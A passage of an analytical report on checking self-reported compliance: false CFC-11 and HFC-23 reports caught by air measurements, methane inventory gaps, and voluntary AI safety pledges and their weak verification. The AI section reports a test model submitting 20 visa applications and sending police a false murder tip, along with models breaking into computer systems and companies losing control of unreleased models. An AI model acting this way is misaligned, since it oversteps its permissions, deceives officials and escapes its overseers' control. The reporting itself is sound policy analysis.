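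So far there is much more evidence about how hard the reports are to write than about errors in them. UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026) summarizes governments' accounts. Many developing countries rely on a few trained people, foreign consultants and funding that ends with each project, much as Greece relied on a contractor in 2007. Many also found that preparing a report improved coordination between ministries and exposed gaps in their data. The lead reviewers concluded in 2026 that new working methods had improved the quality and efficiency of reviews (UNFCCC, 2026). However, they were assessing their own work, and better-run reviews do not necessarily produce more accurate inventories.

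Reviewers under the Paris Agreement have less power than the team that went to Athens had. Under the current handbook, they should be "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive" and respect national sovereignty. They can recommend improvements but cannot replace a country's figures with their own, and no enforcement branch can suspend the country from emissions trading. A separate committee considers compliance, but it does not impose penalties either.

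The rules also make it harder to distinguish a country that can't report in full from one that chooses not to. Developing countries that need "flexibility" may report fewer years or less detail. Each government decides for itself whether it needs this, and reviewers may not question whether it lacks the capacity to report in full. This protects poor countries from unfair criticism, and most of those using it probably do need it, but a government that wanted to hide something could use it too.

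UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports* gives 31 December 2026 as the deadline for the next reports. Many developing countries told the secretariat in the first half of the year that they had not yet had their first review, so some may have to write a second report before learning what was wrong with the first.

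## CFC-11 and HFC-23: false reports found by measuring the air

Climate reviewers rarely have independent figures to check a government's statistics against, but for some industrial gases, measurements of the air provide them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, requires its members to report how much of each controlled gas they produce. Scientists at remote stations separately measure how much of these gases is in the air. For two of them, CFC-11 and HFC-23, the measurements contradicted the reports.

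### CFC-11: production that had officially ended

Manufacturers once used CFC-11 to make insulating foam. The gas damages the ozone layer, so the protocol's members agreed to end production by 2010, and they reported almost none from 2006 onward. Old foam in buildings and appliances still leaked CFC-11, and in 2008 foam and other products held about 1.4 million tonnes of it. With little new gas going into products, the leaks should have shrunk, and the concentration in the air should have fallen faster each year.

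Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that emissions had risen, contrary to what countries had reported. The concentration of CFC-11 in the air fell by a steady 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 a year in 2015–2017.

Turning these numbers into emissions takes some simple accounting:

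emissions = amount destroyed in the atmosphere + change in the amount in the air

Around 2016 the air held about 230 parts per trillion of CFC-11, or roughly 5.3 million tonnes. Natural processes destroy about one part in 57.5 each year, which is 92,000 tonnes. Without any emissions, the total would have dropped by that amount, but it dropped by only about 23,000 tonnes. Emissions must therefore have been about

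92,000 − 23,000 = 69,000 tonnes

With a fuller model, Montzka and colleagues estimated CFC-11 emissions of 67,000 tonnes a year for 2014 to 2016. That was 13,000 tonnes (give or take 5,000) more than the yearly average for 2002 to 2012.

The researchers considered innocent explanations for the increase. Changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere could have slowed the gas's destruction, but their simulations suggested that this accounted for at most half of the increase. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by half, as it would if emissions in the north had risen. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, autumn air from eastern Asia began to carry extra CFC-11 along with other industrial gases, a pattern absent before 2013. Old foam was an unlikely source because it would have had to leak at twice its earlier rate. Demolishing old buildings should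 have raised emissions in rich countries first, but American emissions were falling.

The remaining explanation was new production that nobody had reported. Ross Salawitch, an atmospheric scientist not involved in the study, called it "rogue production" (Associated Press, 2018).

### Tracing the gas to eastern China

A global total cannot show where a gas comes from, so researchers use stations close enough to industrial areas to record spikes when polluted air passes over. They run a weather model to work out which areas the air crossed and how much a given emission from each area would raise the reading. Suppose that, by the model's estimate, a region emitting 1,000 tonnes a year would cause a spike of 2 parts per trillion. If the station measures a spike of 6, the region is emitting about 3,000 tonnes a year.

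Real studies involve many spikes and many possible source regions, so a computer searches for the map of emissions that best fits all the readings. The computer usually starts from a first guess, called a prior, and changes it only as far as the measurements justify. Scientists call this procedure an atmospheric inversion.

Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, applied this approach to measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Eastern China's CFC-11 emissions were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. The increase came mainly from Shandong, Hebei and nearby provinces, according to Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. It accounted for 40 to 60% of the estimated global rise, according to Science News' *Emissions of a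 banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. Measurements from stations outside Asia showed signs of falling emissions in their own regions, but the network covers too little of the world to locate the rest of the increase.

Emissions began to rise around 2013. Scientists published the discovery about five years later and named a source region a year after that. At 13,000 tonnes a year, about 65,000 extra tonnes had escaped by the end of 2017, or about half that if atmospheric circulation explains as much of the measured rise as it might. The illegal producers probably made considerably more than escaped, because much of the gas stays in the foam for years.

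Evidence from the ground soon followed. In the summer of 2018, the New York Times and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that Chinese foam makers were still using CFC-11. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* adds that the Chinese authorities had found and closed some illegal plants. The air samples could not identify the industry responsible, let alone the factory.

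By 2019 eastern China's CFC-11 emissions had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year, below their 2008–2012 average of 7,200. Such a rapid fall so soon after the exposure suggests that publicity and enforcement worked, although we cannot know how long the production would have lasted without them.

### HFC-23: the destruction that did not show up in the air

HFC-23 does little harm to the ozone layer, but over a century a tonne of it warms the climate as much as 14,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Factories produce it unintentionally when they make HCFC-22, a refrigerant and a raw material for plastics such as Teflon. Without controls, a plant releases 1 to 4 tonnes of HFC-23 for every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22. The plant can destroy the gas instead. The Chemical Engineer's *Ultra-potent greenhouse gases still ‘major problem’* puts the cost well below $1 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent.

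Until 2014, rich countries paid factories in developing countries to destroy HFC-23, under a United Nations scheme that verified the destruction. Reports and air measurements agreed well in those years. Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Decision XXXVI/3*, calculate an average difference of only 700 tonnes a year from 1995 to 2014.

After the payments ended, China and India adopted their own programmes. China reported that it had prevented 45% of its HFC-23 emissions in 2015, 93% in 2016 and 98% in 2017. In October 2016, India ordered its producers to destroy all of their HFC-23. Stanley, Say and colleagues calculated in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (2020) that these measures should have cut global emissions by 87% between 2014 and 2017. Instead, emissions reached a record 15,900 tonnes in 2018. Adam, Western and colleagues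 found in *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (2024) a higher peak of 17,300 tonnes in 2019.

The table's 2017 figures come from Stanley and colleagues, its 2021 figures from Adam and colleagues, and its 2024 figures from *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026), a report by TEAP, the protocol's technical panel. The 2024 range includes estimates for sources that governments do not have to report under the protocol.

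| Year | Global emissions according to reports (tonnes) | Global emissions inferred from the air (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2,400 | 14,900 |
| 2021 | 2,800 | 15,500 |
| 2024 | 1,500–3,500 | 14,000 |

For 2024, governments reported only 1,003 tonnes of HFC-23 to the protocol. China accounted for 938 tonnes and India for none. TEAP cannot explain the remaining gap of about 10,000 tonnes and questions whether the reports are complete. Over a century, that much HFC-23 warms the climate as much as 147 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

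Measurements at Gosan imply that eastern China alone emitted about 5,600 tonnes in 2023, while the Chinese government reported 900 for the whole country. The difference accounts for roughly 40% of the global gap. Most of the rest cannot be located because there are no recent regional estimates for India, Russia, the United States, Mexico or Argentina. India's report of zero emissions has been neither confirmed nor refuted. Its programme should have prevented only about 1,900 tonnes in 2017, too little for Stanley and colleagues to tell from the global total whether it had worked.

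Factories may be destroying less HFC-23 than they report, unreported plants may be making HCFC-22, or there may be a source that nobody has identified. The evidence favours the first explanation. The gap between reported and measured emissions opened in 2015, just as reported destruction began to climb, and TEAP has found no significant new source that started around then. Stanley and colleagues calculate that if China's reported cuts were real, India's emissions would have had to rise by 690% between 2015 and 2017, or those of developed countries by 780%, unless there was a huge amount of hidden production. Factories are clearly destroying some HFC-23, since global emissions are about half of what HCFC-22 plants would release if they destroyed none.

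A country can also file a false report without breaking a treaty. The protocol's Kigali Amendment requires countries to destroy HFC-23 "to the extent practicable", but it took effect in China only on 15 September 2021 (Society of Environmental Journalists, 2023). Releases before then did not break that rule, even if China's figures for destruction were wrong. The amendment's vague wording leaves room to argue about how much a factory should destroy, but not about how many tonnes it released.

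Smaller mismatches appear in countries that nobody suspects of a large deception. Measurements suggest that seven countries in north-western Europe, including Britain, France and Germany, together emit about 150 tonnes a year, but they reported 20. Air data imply that South Korea emitted 230 tonnes in 2023, but it reported fewer than 10 under the protocol. These amounts explain very little of the global gap, but they show that even well-run reporting systems can have large percentage errors.

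Exposure has done less to correct the HFC-23 reports than it did to stop CFC-11 production. More than four years after Stanley and colleagues published their findings, global HFC-23 emissions were only modestly below their peak. Inspectors could close any CFC-11 plant they found because it was illegal, but HCFC-22 plants are legal, so inspectors have to establish how much HFC-23 each one destroys throughout the year. The Daily Climate's *China’s chemical plants release dangerous greenhouse gas far above reported levels* describes new Chinese draft rules as unenforced.

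### Comparing methane inventories with the air

CFC-11 has no significant natural source, and the atmosphere produces only a little HFC-23. The main greenhouse gases are harder to check because forests, wetlands and soils also release or absorb them. *Global greenhouse gas reconciliation 2022* (Deng, Ciais and colleagues, 2025) compared national inventories with 22 global inversions for carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide.

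For carbon dioxide, the inversions could test only what countries reported about their land, because they took fossil fuel emissions as given. They could not have revealed an error like China's missing coal. For nitrous oxide, the estimates varied so widely that in most cases they could not prove an inventory wrong. Methane gave the clearest results. The table covers the 2010s except where it gives other years.

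| Country or group | Source of methane | Estimate from the air compared with the inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Persian Gulf states | Fossil fuels | 8 to 9 times as high |
| Kazakhstan and Turkmenistan | Fossil fuels | Twice as high |
| India | All human activity | More than 50% higher |
| Pakistan | All human activity | More than 50% higher |
| Mexico | All human activity | About the same |
| United States | All human activity | About 10% lower (from 2000 or 2010 to 2020) |
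| Venezuela | Fossil fuels | About a quarter as high (2010) |

The Gulf figure looks bad partly because these countries rarely reported. Oman's only figure was for 1994, Iraq's for 1997 and Qatar's for 2007, and Deng and colleagues had to estimate the years between reports. Most countries' inventories also leave out very large leaks from oil and gas sites. These leaks can release more than 20 tonnes of methane an hour but usually last less than a day, so calculations based on average equipment miss them.

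India's gap has a different likely cause. Its inventory estimated livestock methane with the IPCC's standard 2006 factors. The IPCC's revised 2019 methods give livestock emissions 48 to 60% higher, which would bring the inventory much closer to the measurements. So the Indian government could have followed the accepted method honestly and still reported far too little.

Venezuela reported much higher emissions than the air data implied. Deng and colleagues suggest that its inventory may not reflect the collapse in oil production after 2015, but this cannot explain a gap that already existed in 2010.

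The inversions also have weaknesses. Some of the methane they attribute to people in Brazil may come from wetlands. The network has no ground stations in the Gulf states, although a satellite gets frequent clear views of the region. Small countries' emissions are hard to separate from those of their neighbours, and emissions in Turkmenistan may be attributed to Kazakhstan.

The prior, which is the map of emissions the calculation starts from, can also determine the result. With one map, estimated US methane emissions stayed roughly level after 2010, while with another they grew by 24% by 2020. For Russia, changing the map raised the satellite-based estimate by 45%. An accusation that depended on the choice of map would be unfair. Estimates from satellites and ground stations usually differ from the inventories in the same direction, which is more reassuring because the two sets of measurements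 are independent.

### Who is responsible for a false figure

A gap between reported emissions and emissions estimated from air measurements is good evidence of a false report when natural sources are negligible and the gap is far larger than the uncertainty. The CFC-11 gap meets this test, and reports from factories support the conclusion. The gap for India's methane inventory does not, because an outdated emission factor could explain most of it. The case against China's HFC-23 reports is strong but less complete. A method that had always been faulty should also have produced a gap before 2015, but an unknown source remains possible.

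Reports sometimes differ because they cover different things. For 2021, Russia reported about 1,100 tonnes of HFC-23 to the climate convention and none to the Montreal Protocol. TEAP explains that countries use different methods for the two, and that some do not account for destruction when they report to the climate convention. Both figures may follow their own reporting rules, but a reader who saw only one would be misled.

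Proving that a figure is false does not show who lied. As with China's coal statistics, the error may have begun with the people who supplied the data. The illegal producers of CFC-11 had strong reasons to hide it from the Chinese government, so officials may have sincerely reported that production had ended. In that case, the government's report was inaccurate, but only the producers misreported strategically. Air samples cannot show whether this happened or whether officials knew about the production and ignored it.

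Measurements from a station hundreds of kilometres away can embarrass a government, but on their own they do little to deter the owner of one factory among many. The owner has reason to worry only if the government sends inspectors.

Officials have less excuse for not knowing about HFC-23, because China reports emissions from 23 facilities and so knows where to look. A plant manager who saves money by releasing the gas may have given the ministry a false figure at first, and the ministry may have believed it. But the mismatch between reported and measured emissions has been public since January 2020. A government that keeps passing on such figures without measuring the plants' emissions shares responsibility for them. The same would be true of a government that repeated an AI company's safety claims after outsiders had found evidence against them.

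## Company pledges to governments on AI safety, 2023 to 2026

AI companies signed five main sets of voluntary safety pledges between July 2023 and December 2026. These pledges mostly let the companies choose what to report, in which format and by what date, whereas climate treaties specify all three for their members.

| Pledge | Who signed | Main promises | Who gets the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
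| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 companies at first, 16 by July 2024 | Test models, protect them from theft, share information about risks | The public, on each model's abilities, limits and safety tests |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, later 20 | Publish a safety framework with risk thresholds | The public, with more detail for governments |
| White House joint commitment, September 2026 | 6 companies | Internal controls, an internal safety team, an outside auditor | A committee of the company's own board |
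| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | 9 governments and 9 companies | Common testing methods, disclosure of risks, ways to shut models down | The public, through a planned collection of test findings |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Several companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Safe and honest AI under human control | Unclear |

### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024.

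The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders test their models for dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), and to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They promised to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model. They also promised to reward outsiders for reporting flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on their models, study risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

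The July text covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company that trailed the leaders could release a new model that the pledges did not cover. In September the White House extended the scope to any model more powerful than the company's own best. The White House did not set up a way to monitor whether companies kept their pledges.

A year after the first pledges, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* described compliance as patchy. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed the companies' safety work, said that most of them technically met most commitments but often did so weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta, for example, paid outsiders for finding flaws but excluded "jailbreaks", tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. OpenAI's programme excluded flaws in its models altogether. The pledges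 also included testing whether models could copy themselves. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for this, although Meta said it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a step towards self-replication.

The vague wording made it hard to call any of this a breach. Stein-Perlman thought that even a reward programme with large exclusions arguably complied.

### Scoring 16 companies on what they disclosed

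In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked all 16 companies against all eight commitments. They split the pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. For instance, the promise to protect model weights became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access them.

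A company earned a point if its own published documents showed it had done what the indicator described. The researchers searched by hand and with an AI search tool, and reviewed hundreds of documents from before the end of 2024. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They considered this fairer because each company could then control its score by deciding what to publish.

The average score was 54% in the conference version of the paper and 52% in an earlier version, and the other main results were the same in both. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of the 30 points). Apple, which had signed only about five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, with 13% (four points). The six highest scorers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and each scored at least 60%.

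The companies did worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17%, or 8 of a possible 48 points. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned those points, and the other 11 companies scored zero.

A zero means that outsiders could not tell from a company's publications whether it had kept its promise to protect its weights. The company may still have good security and say nothing about it, perhaps to avoid helping thieves. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and some signatories had few weights to protect because they barely develop models of their own. Wang and colleagues think companies could probably reveal more without harming their security or their business.

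A high score is also weak evidence of safety, because a company can document a practice that does not work well. According to a Washington Post article cited by Transformer, OpenAI rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into one week. A whistleblower told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. Under Wang and colleagues' rules, an account like this could not lower OpenAI's score. Similarly, the yearly count of biological weapons declarations provides little evidence of whether their contents are true.

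The scores also do not show that the pledges changed what companies did. Early signatories tended to score higher, but they included the largest developers, which might have tested their models and published the results anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, six months after making a pledge, what they have done to keep it and whether they would have done it without the pledge. They also want governments to word each commitment precisely, state what evidence would show that a company has kept it, and tailor it to the kind of company that signs.

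### The Seoul commitments: frameworks on a deadline

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a promise that was much easier to check. Each would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In the framework, the company had to set the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and it promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Companies would also tell the public how they were carrying out their frameworks, except where this could create danger or reveal sensitive business information, and would give governments more detail. Four more companies signed later. The signatories included firms from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, whereas American companies dominated the White House list.

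Anyone can check whether a document was published by a given date, and this deadline clearly had an effect. Wildeford, writing from the Paris summit, listed new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42, an updated one from Google DeepMind, and a progress report from OpenAI. Anthropic had published its framework in 2023, before the Seoul summit.

Other signatories, including the French company Mistral AI, had no framework ready. xAI met the deadline with a draft that did not apply to the models it was then developing. The company promised a revised version within three months but took six.

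Some companies later weakened their frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protection. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise from its first framework to pause training more capable models if its safety measures could not keep pace.

Such changes do not necessarily break the Seoul commitments, because each company sets its own thresholds and can rewrite them. The deadline led companies to produce documents, which is more than the 2023 pledges achieved for model weights, but it did not keep the required contents fixed long enough to hold any company to them.

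### The joint commitment of September 2026

In 2026, a series of incidents in which AI models broke into computer systems put the companies under new pressure, and several developers called for a slower pace. On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed pledges in 2023, did not sign this one.

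The accord, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, calls for four layers of control. A company must monitor its models during training and use for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and ensure the models do not enter computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses them. All of them report to an independent committee of the company's board.

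These reports therefore go to the company's own directors. The government and the public would learn the results only if someone passed them on. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but as Duball notes, the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

On the day of the signing, the New York Times, which had seen company emails, reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under the accord, an internal team or an outside auditor might hear such concerns, but anyone else outside the company would still learn of them only if the company disclosed them or someone leaked them.

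Ten days later, the administration announced a requirement to report incidents. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) describes what prompted it. Anthropic had told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. An Anthropic model had also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Officials processed none of the applications, and the model had not hacked the department's systems.

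The White House task force on AI, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, responded that every AI company must disclose incidents immediately. It said this was "not optional" but did not explain how it would enforce the rule or punish a company that did not disclose an incident.

Anthropic's disclosure is credible because it went against the company's own interest. But the company discovered the incidents only in late September, months after the first visa application, and a duty to report cannot make a company disclose incidents it has not noticed. Anthropic's public account also left out details about the government agencies involved, which came from officials instead.

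### What the December deadlines require

The September accord had no dates. On 3 December 2026, the task force and the six companies agreed on dates, and the White House published them that evening. The first two columns of the table draw on Stan and on The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

| Deadline | Promise | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can delay a launch |
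| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what the auditor may see, when the work ends and who reads the findings |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | How soon the controls must work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Who decides what the minimum is |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance | What follows if the committee finds a problem |

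A company could keep its promise by signing a contract with an auditor on 31 December, before the auditor had examined anything. The board committee might then have little outside evidence to consider when it met a month later. The companies also choose their own auditors, which gives an auditor who wants repeat business a reason to be lenient.

The last promise uses the word "aim", so a company could miss the date without breaking the promise. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what repercussions, if any, a company would face for missing them.

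The dates are still an improvement because, as with the Seoul frameworks, they give outsiders something to check. On 1 January, outsiders can ask each company whether it has an auditor and who it is, and a refusal to answer will at least show reluctance.

The government may ask for more. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force adopted its charter in mid-October, starting a 120-day period to consider how the government should handle AI's rapid development. It asked the president's science advisers to assess the risks in three areas, including "model control and accountability". The period ends in February 2027, soon after the board committees are due to meet.

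### The Paris Declaration and the Dumfries House Principles

Of the five, only the Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026 is an international text that governments and companies signed together. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom signed it, along with Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, did not sign. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both this declaration and the September accord.

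The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) contains some firm promises. Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to building in ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Including training and internal use matters because the public reports promised in 2023 were mainly about released models. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public collection of them. If they do this, readers could compare companies' test results, which is rarely possible when each system card follows its own format.

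Other passages commit the signatories to much less. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and consistent with what they already do. On serious incidents, the signatories "recognize the value" of better reporting and of exploring whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help, but they do not promise to create one. The declaration cites an urgent need for "tangible and immediate results" in incident reporting and verification, but it sets no deadline and names nobody to check compliance. It builds on existing efforts, including the G7's Hiroshima Process.

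The governments promise secure channels through which employees can raise concerns about serious risks without fear of retaliation. These channels could be more useful for verification than many of the disclosure promises. Employees of an AI company may know what an official report leaves out, as did the defectors who exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme. The channels' usefulness will depend largely on whether national laws protect the people who use them.

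The Dumfries House Principles followed in early December. King Charles III had invited AI developers and others to Dumfries House in Scotland about two months earlier. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with British-American relations, drafted the text, and the signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. The ten principles call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and remains under human control. They also cover fairness, human dignity and the environment.

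LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles are binding. They set out values rather than tasks, so an outsider would struggle to show that a company had broken them, for example by proving that a model was not honest "by design". A company could sincerely report that it upheld all ten principles without disclosing anything about a particular model.

### Government access before release, on undisclosed terms

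The American arrangement for early access to new models could be much stronger than any of these pledges, because it lets government testers check what a developer says about its model. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that this access is voluntary and can last up to 30 days, and that by August the White House had finalized the framework setting its terms but did not release the text.

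The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, requested the US AI evaluation framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. In mid-September the government released 132 pages of records, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found that they revealed very little. The nonprofit narrowed its request to the framework itself, the terms given to companies that join a related information clearinghouse, the identity of the "trusted partners" involved, and the legal authority for the scheme.

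On 30 October the government refused to release any of its 30 records on the AI framework. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index of these records, which total 60 pages and include a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government cited exemptions for classified information, material protected by other laws, and internal deliberations. It refused despite a September agreement with the organization, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

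There are good reasons to keep some details of the testing secret. A list of exact test questions, for example, could help a developer train its model to pass. The reasons for not telling the public which models the framework covers or what legal authority it rests on are less clear. New START kept some data secret, but anyone could read its inspection rules and judge how hard it would be to cheat.

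Without the terms, outsiders cannot tell how reassured to be when told that the government has tested a model. The testers may have had a month with the finished model and full freedom to probe it, or a few days with an earlier version. Marcus also doubts that the scheme is voluntary in practice and argues that the administration is regulating AI through a secret framework for deciding which models companies may release.

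The testers' independence is also in question. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) says that the White House recently asked officials at the government's AI safety centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, to report informally to a White House office. The White House also negotiated the September accord and has praised the companies' self-policing, so a critical finding could embarrass it. The reporting arrangement does not show that anyone has changed a test result.

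Foreign governments have to rely on Washington's account of these tests without being able to read the rules behind it.

### Arguments for and against relying on pledges

Supporters value pledges because companies can begin work at once and try different methods while legislators are still debating. Several people told Transformer that the 2023 commitments were a good first step because they gave policymakers prototypes of future rules. Wildeford compares the pledges to aviation safety practices, which airlines adopted through industry associations before regulators made them law. He also warns that rules written too early can do harm, and points to American environmental reviews that have delayed clean energy projects for years.

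He also notes that existing law already applies to AI. When a political consultant used a cloned voice of President Biden in automated calls to voters, regulators fined him $6 million under a telephone law from 1991. On this view, a pledge does not have to cover every harm, because some are already illegal.

Pledges may also create shared norms across borders, since companies can adopt the same practices under different legal systems. Shannon Kellogg, an Amazon executive, said the White House commitments had been a foundation for work with governments around the world. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute calls the September accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions unanswered. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord "a start". Trump defended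 self-policing by saying that the models are so complex that it is very hard for an outsider to examine them.

Critics say the companies should not decide how much outsiders can examine. In a letter to the Senate published by ARI (2026) two weeks before the September accord, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund welcomed the companies' recent promises of transparency, but said they were "only voluntary" and let the companies decide how much to disclose. The coalition wanted the government to set binding standards and require independent audits, without overriding stronger state laws. It also accused the companies of not being fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models.

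Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the risks, because the public suffers the harm from developers' unsafe decisions. Wang and colleagues add that a pledge can do harm if it makes a company appear to have acted when it has changed nothing.

Both camps see a need for binding oversight, and they disagree mainly over how long governments should wait to impose it. Wildeford supports pledges but expects that binding rules will have to follow, and he doubts there is time for the gradual path aviation took. Airlines and their regulators could learn from crashes, whereas a catastrophic AI failure might leave no chance to learn. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer in 2024 that the world would eventually need "external assessments with teeth".

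The record since 2023 partly supports the prototype argument. Safety frameworks began as voluntary, and laws in California and the European Union now hold companies to parts of what they publish. Progress on external checks has been much slower. In July 2023, companies promised external testing of their models, and more than three years later six of them were promising to hire an external auditor.

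## The Hiroshima Process reports on AI risk management

The pledges mostly let each company decide what to report. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, began asking companies the same set of questions. The scheme grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), which the G7 group of large democracies started at its 2023 summit in Japan. HAIP produced a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, such as testing models for risks and protecting them from theft. Organizations answer a questionnaire about how they carry out the code, and the OECD publishes their answers online.

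The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven parts. Twenty-nine of the questions cover how an organization finds and manages risks, informs the public, and governs its own safety work. The other ten cover labels for AI-generated content, research, and benefits to society.

### What the OECD checks

An organization can file a report if its country belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or has signed up to the OECD's recommendation on AI. The organization doesn't have to build large models; one of the first reports came from a preparatory school in South Korea. But in January 2026 the rules still excluded organizations from 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process, including the United Arab Emirates.

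According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that a reporting organization is in an eligible country, has answered every question, and has provided working links. They do not assess whether the answers are true. A disclaimer beside the published reports repeats that the OECD does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" them. The organization must attest that its information is accurate to the best of its knowledge.

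The OECD may ask for supporting information that it won't publish. It may also remove an organization from its list of participants for giving false information or for acting differently from what it reported. But since nobody routinely compares reports with conduct, this would probably happen only if a journalist, a rival or an employee exposed the discrepancy. The penalty is also small, because a company removed from the list can keep selling its models.

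### Who has reported

The OECD published 19 reports in spring 2025 and had received 24 by late November. The Indian company Infosys added one more in December. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) states that fewer than half of the 17 organizations that helped design the questionnaire filed a report. Amazon and other companies promised at the launch to take part, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025). The first deadline was 15 April, but Amazon's report appeared on 31 October.

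A revised questionnaire followed in May 2026. The table compares the two rounds, using the OECD's list as it stood on 30 November 2026.

| | First version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 25 | 35 |
| Major developers that filed | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Major developers that did not | Cohere, Meta, Mistral AI, xAI | Amazon, Meta, Mistral AI, xAI |

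No Chinese developer appears in either round. Of the 25 organizations in the first round, 16 had reported again and nine had not, although the rules require a new report at least every 12 months. Most of the growth between rounds came from newcomers, many of them small French firms. France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026, went from no reports to ten.

When it launched the new version, the OECD (2026) named more than 50 organizations that had pledged to use it. Six months later, about 20 of them had done so, while Amazon, Mistral AI and the Japanese company SoftBank were among those that had not. The pledge set no deadline, so none of them has broken it, but the number of organizations that pledge to report is a poor guide to how many will.

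### What the first 24 reports contained

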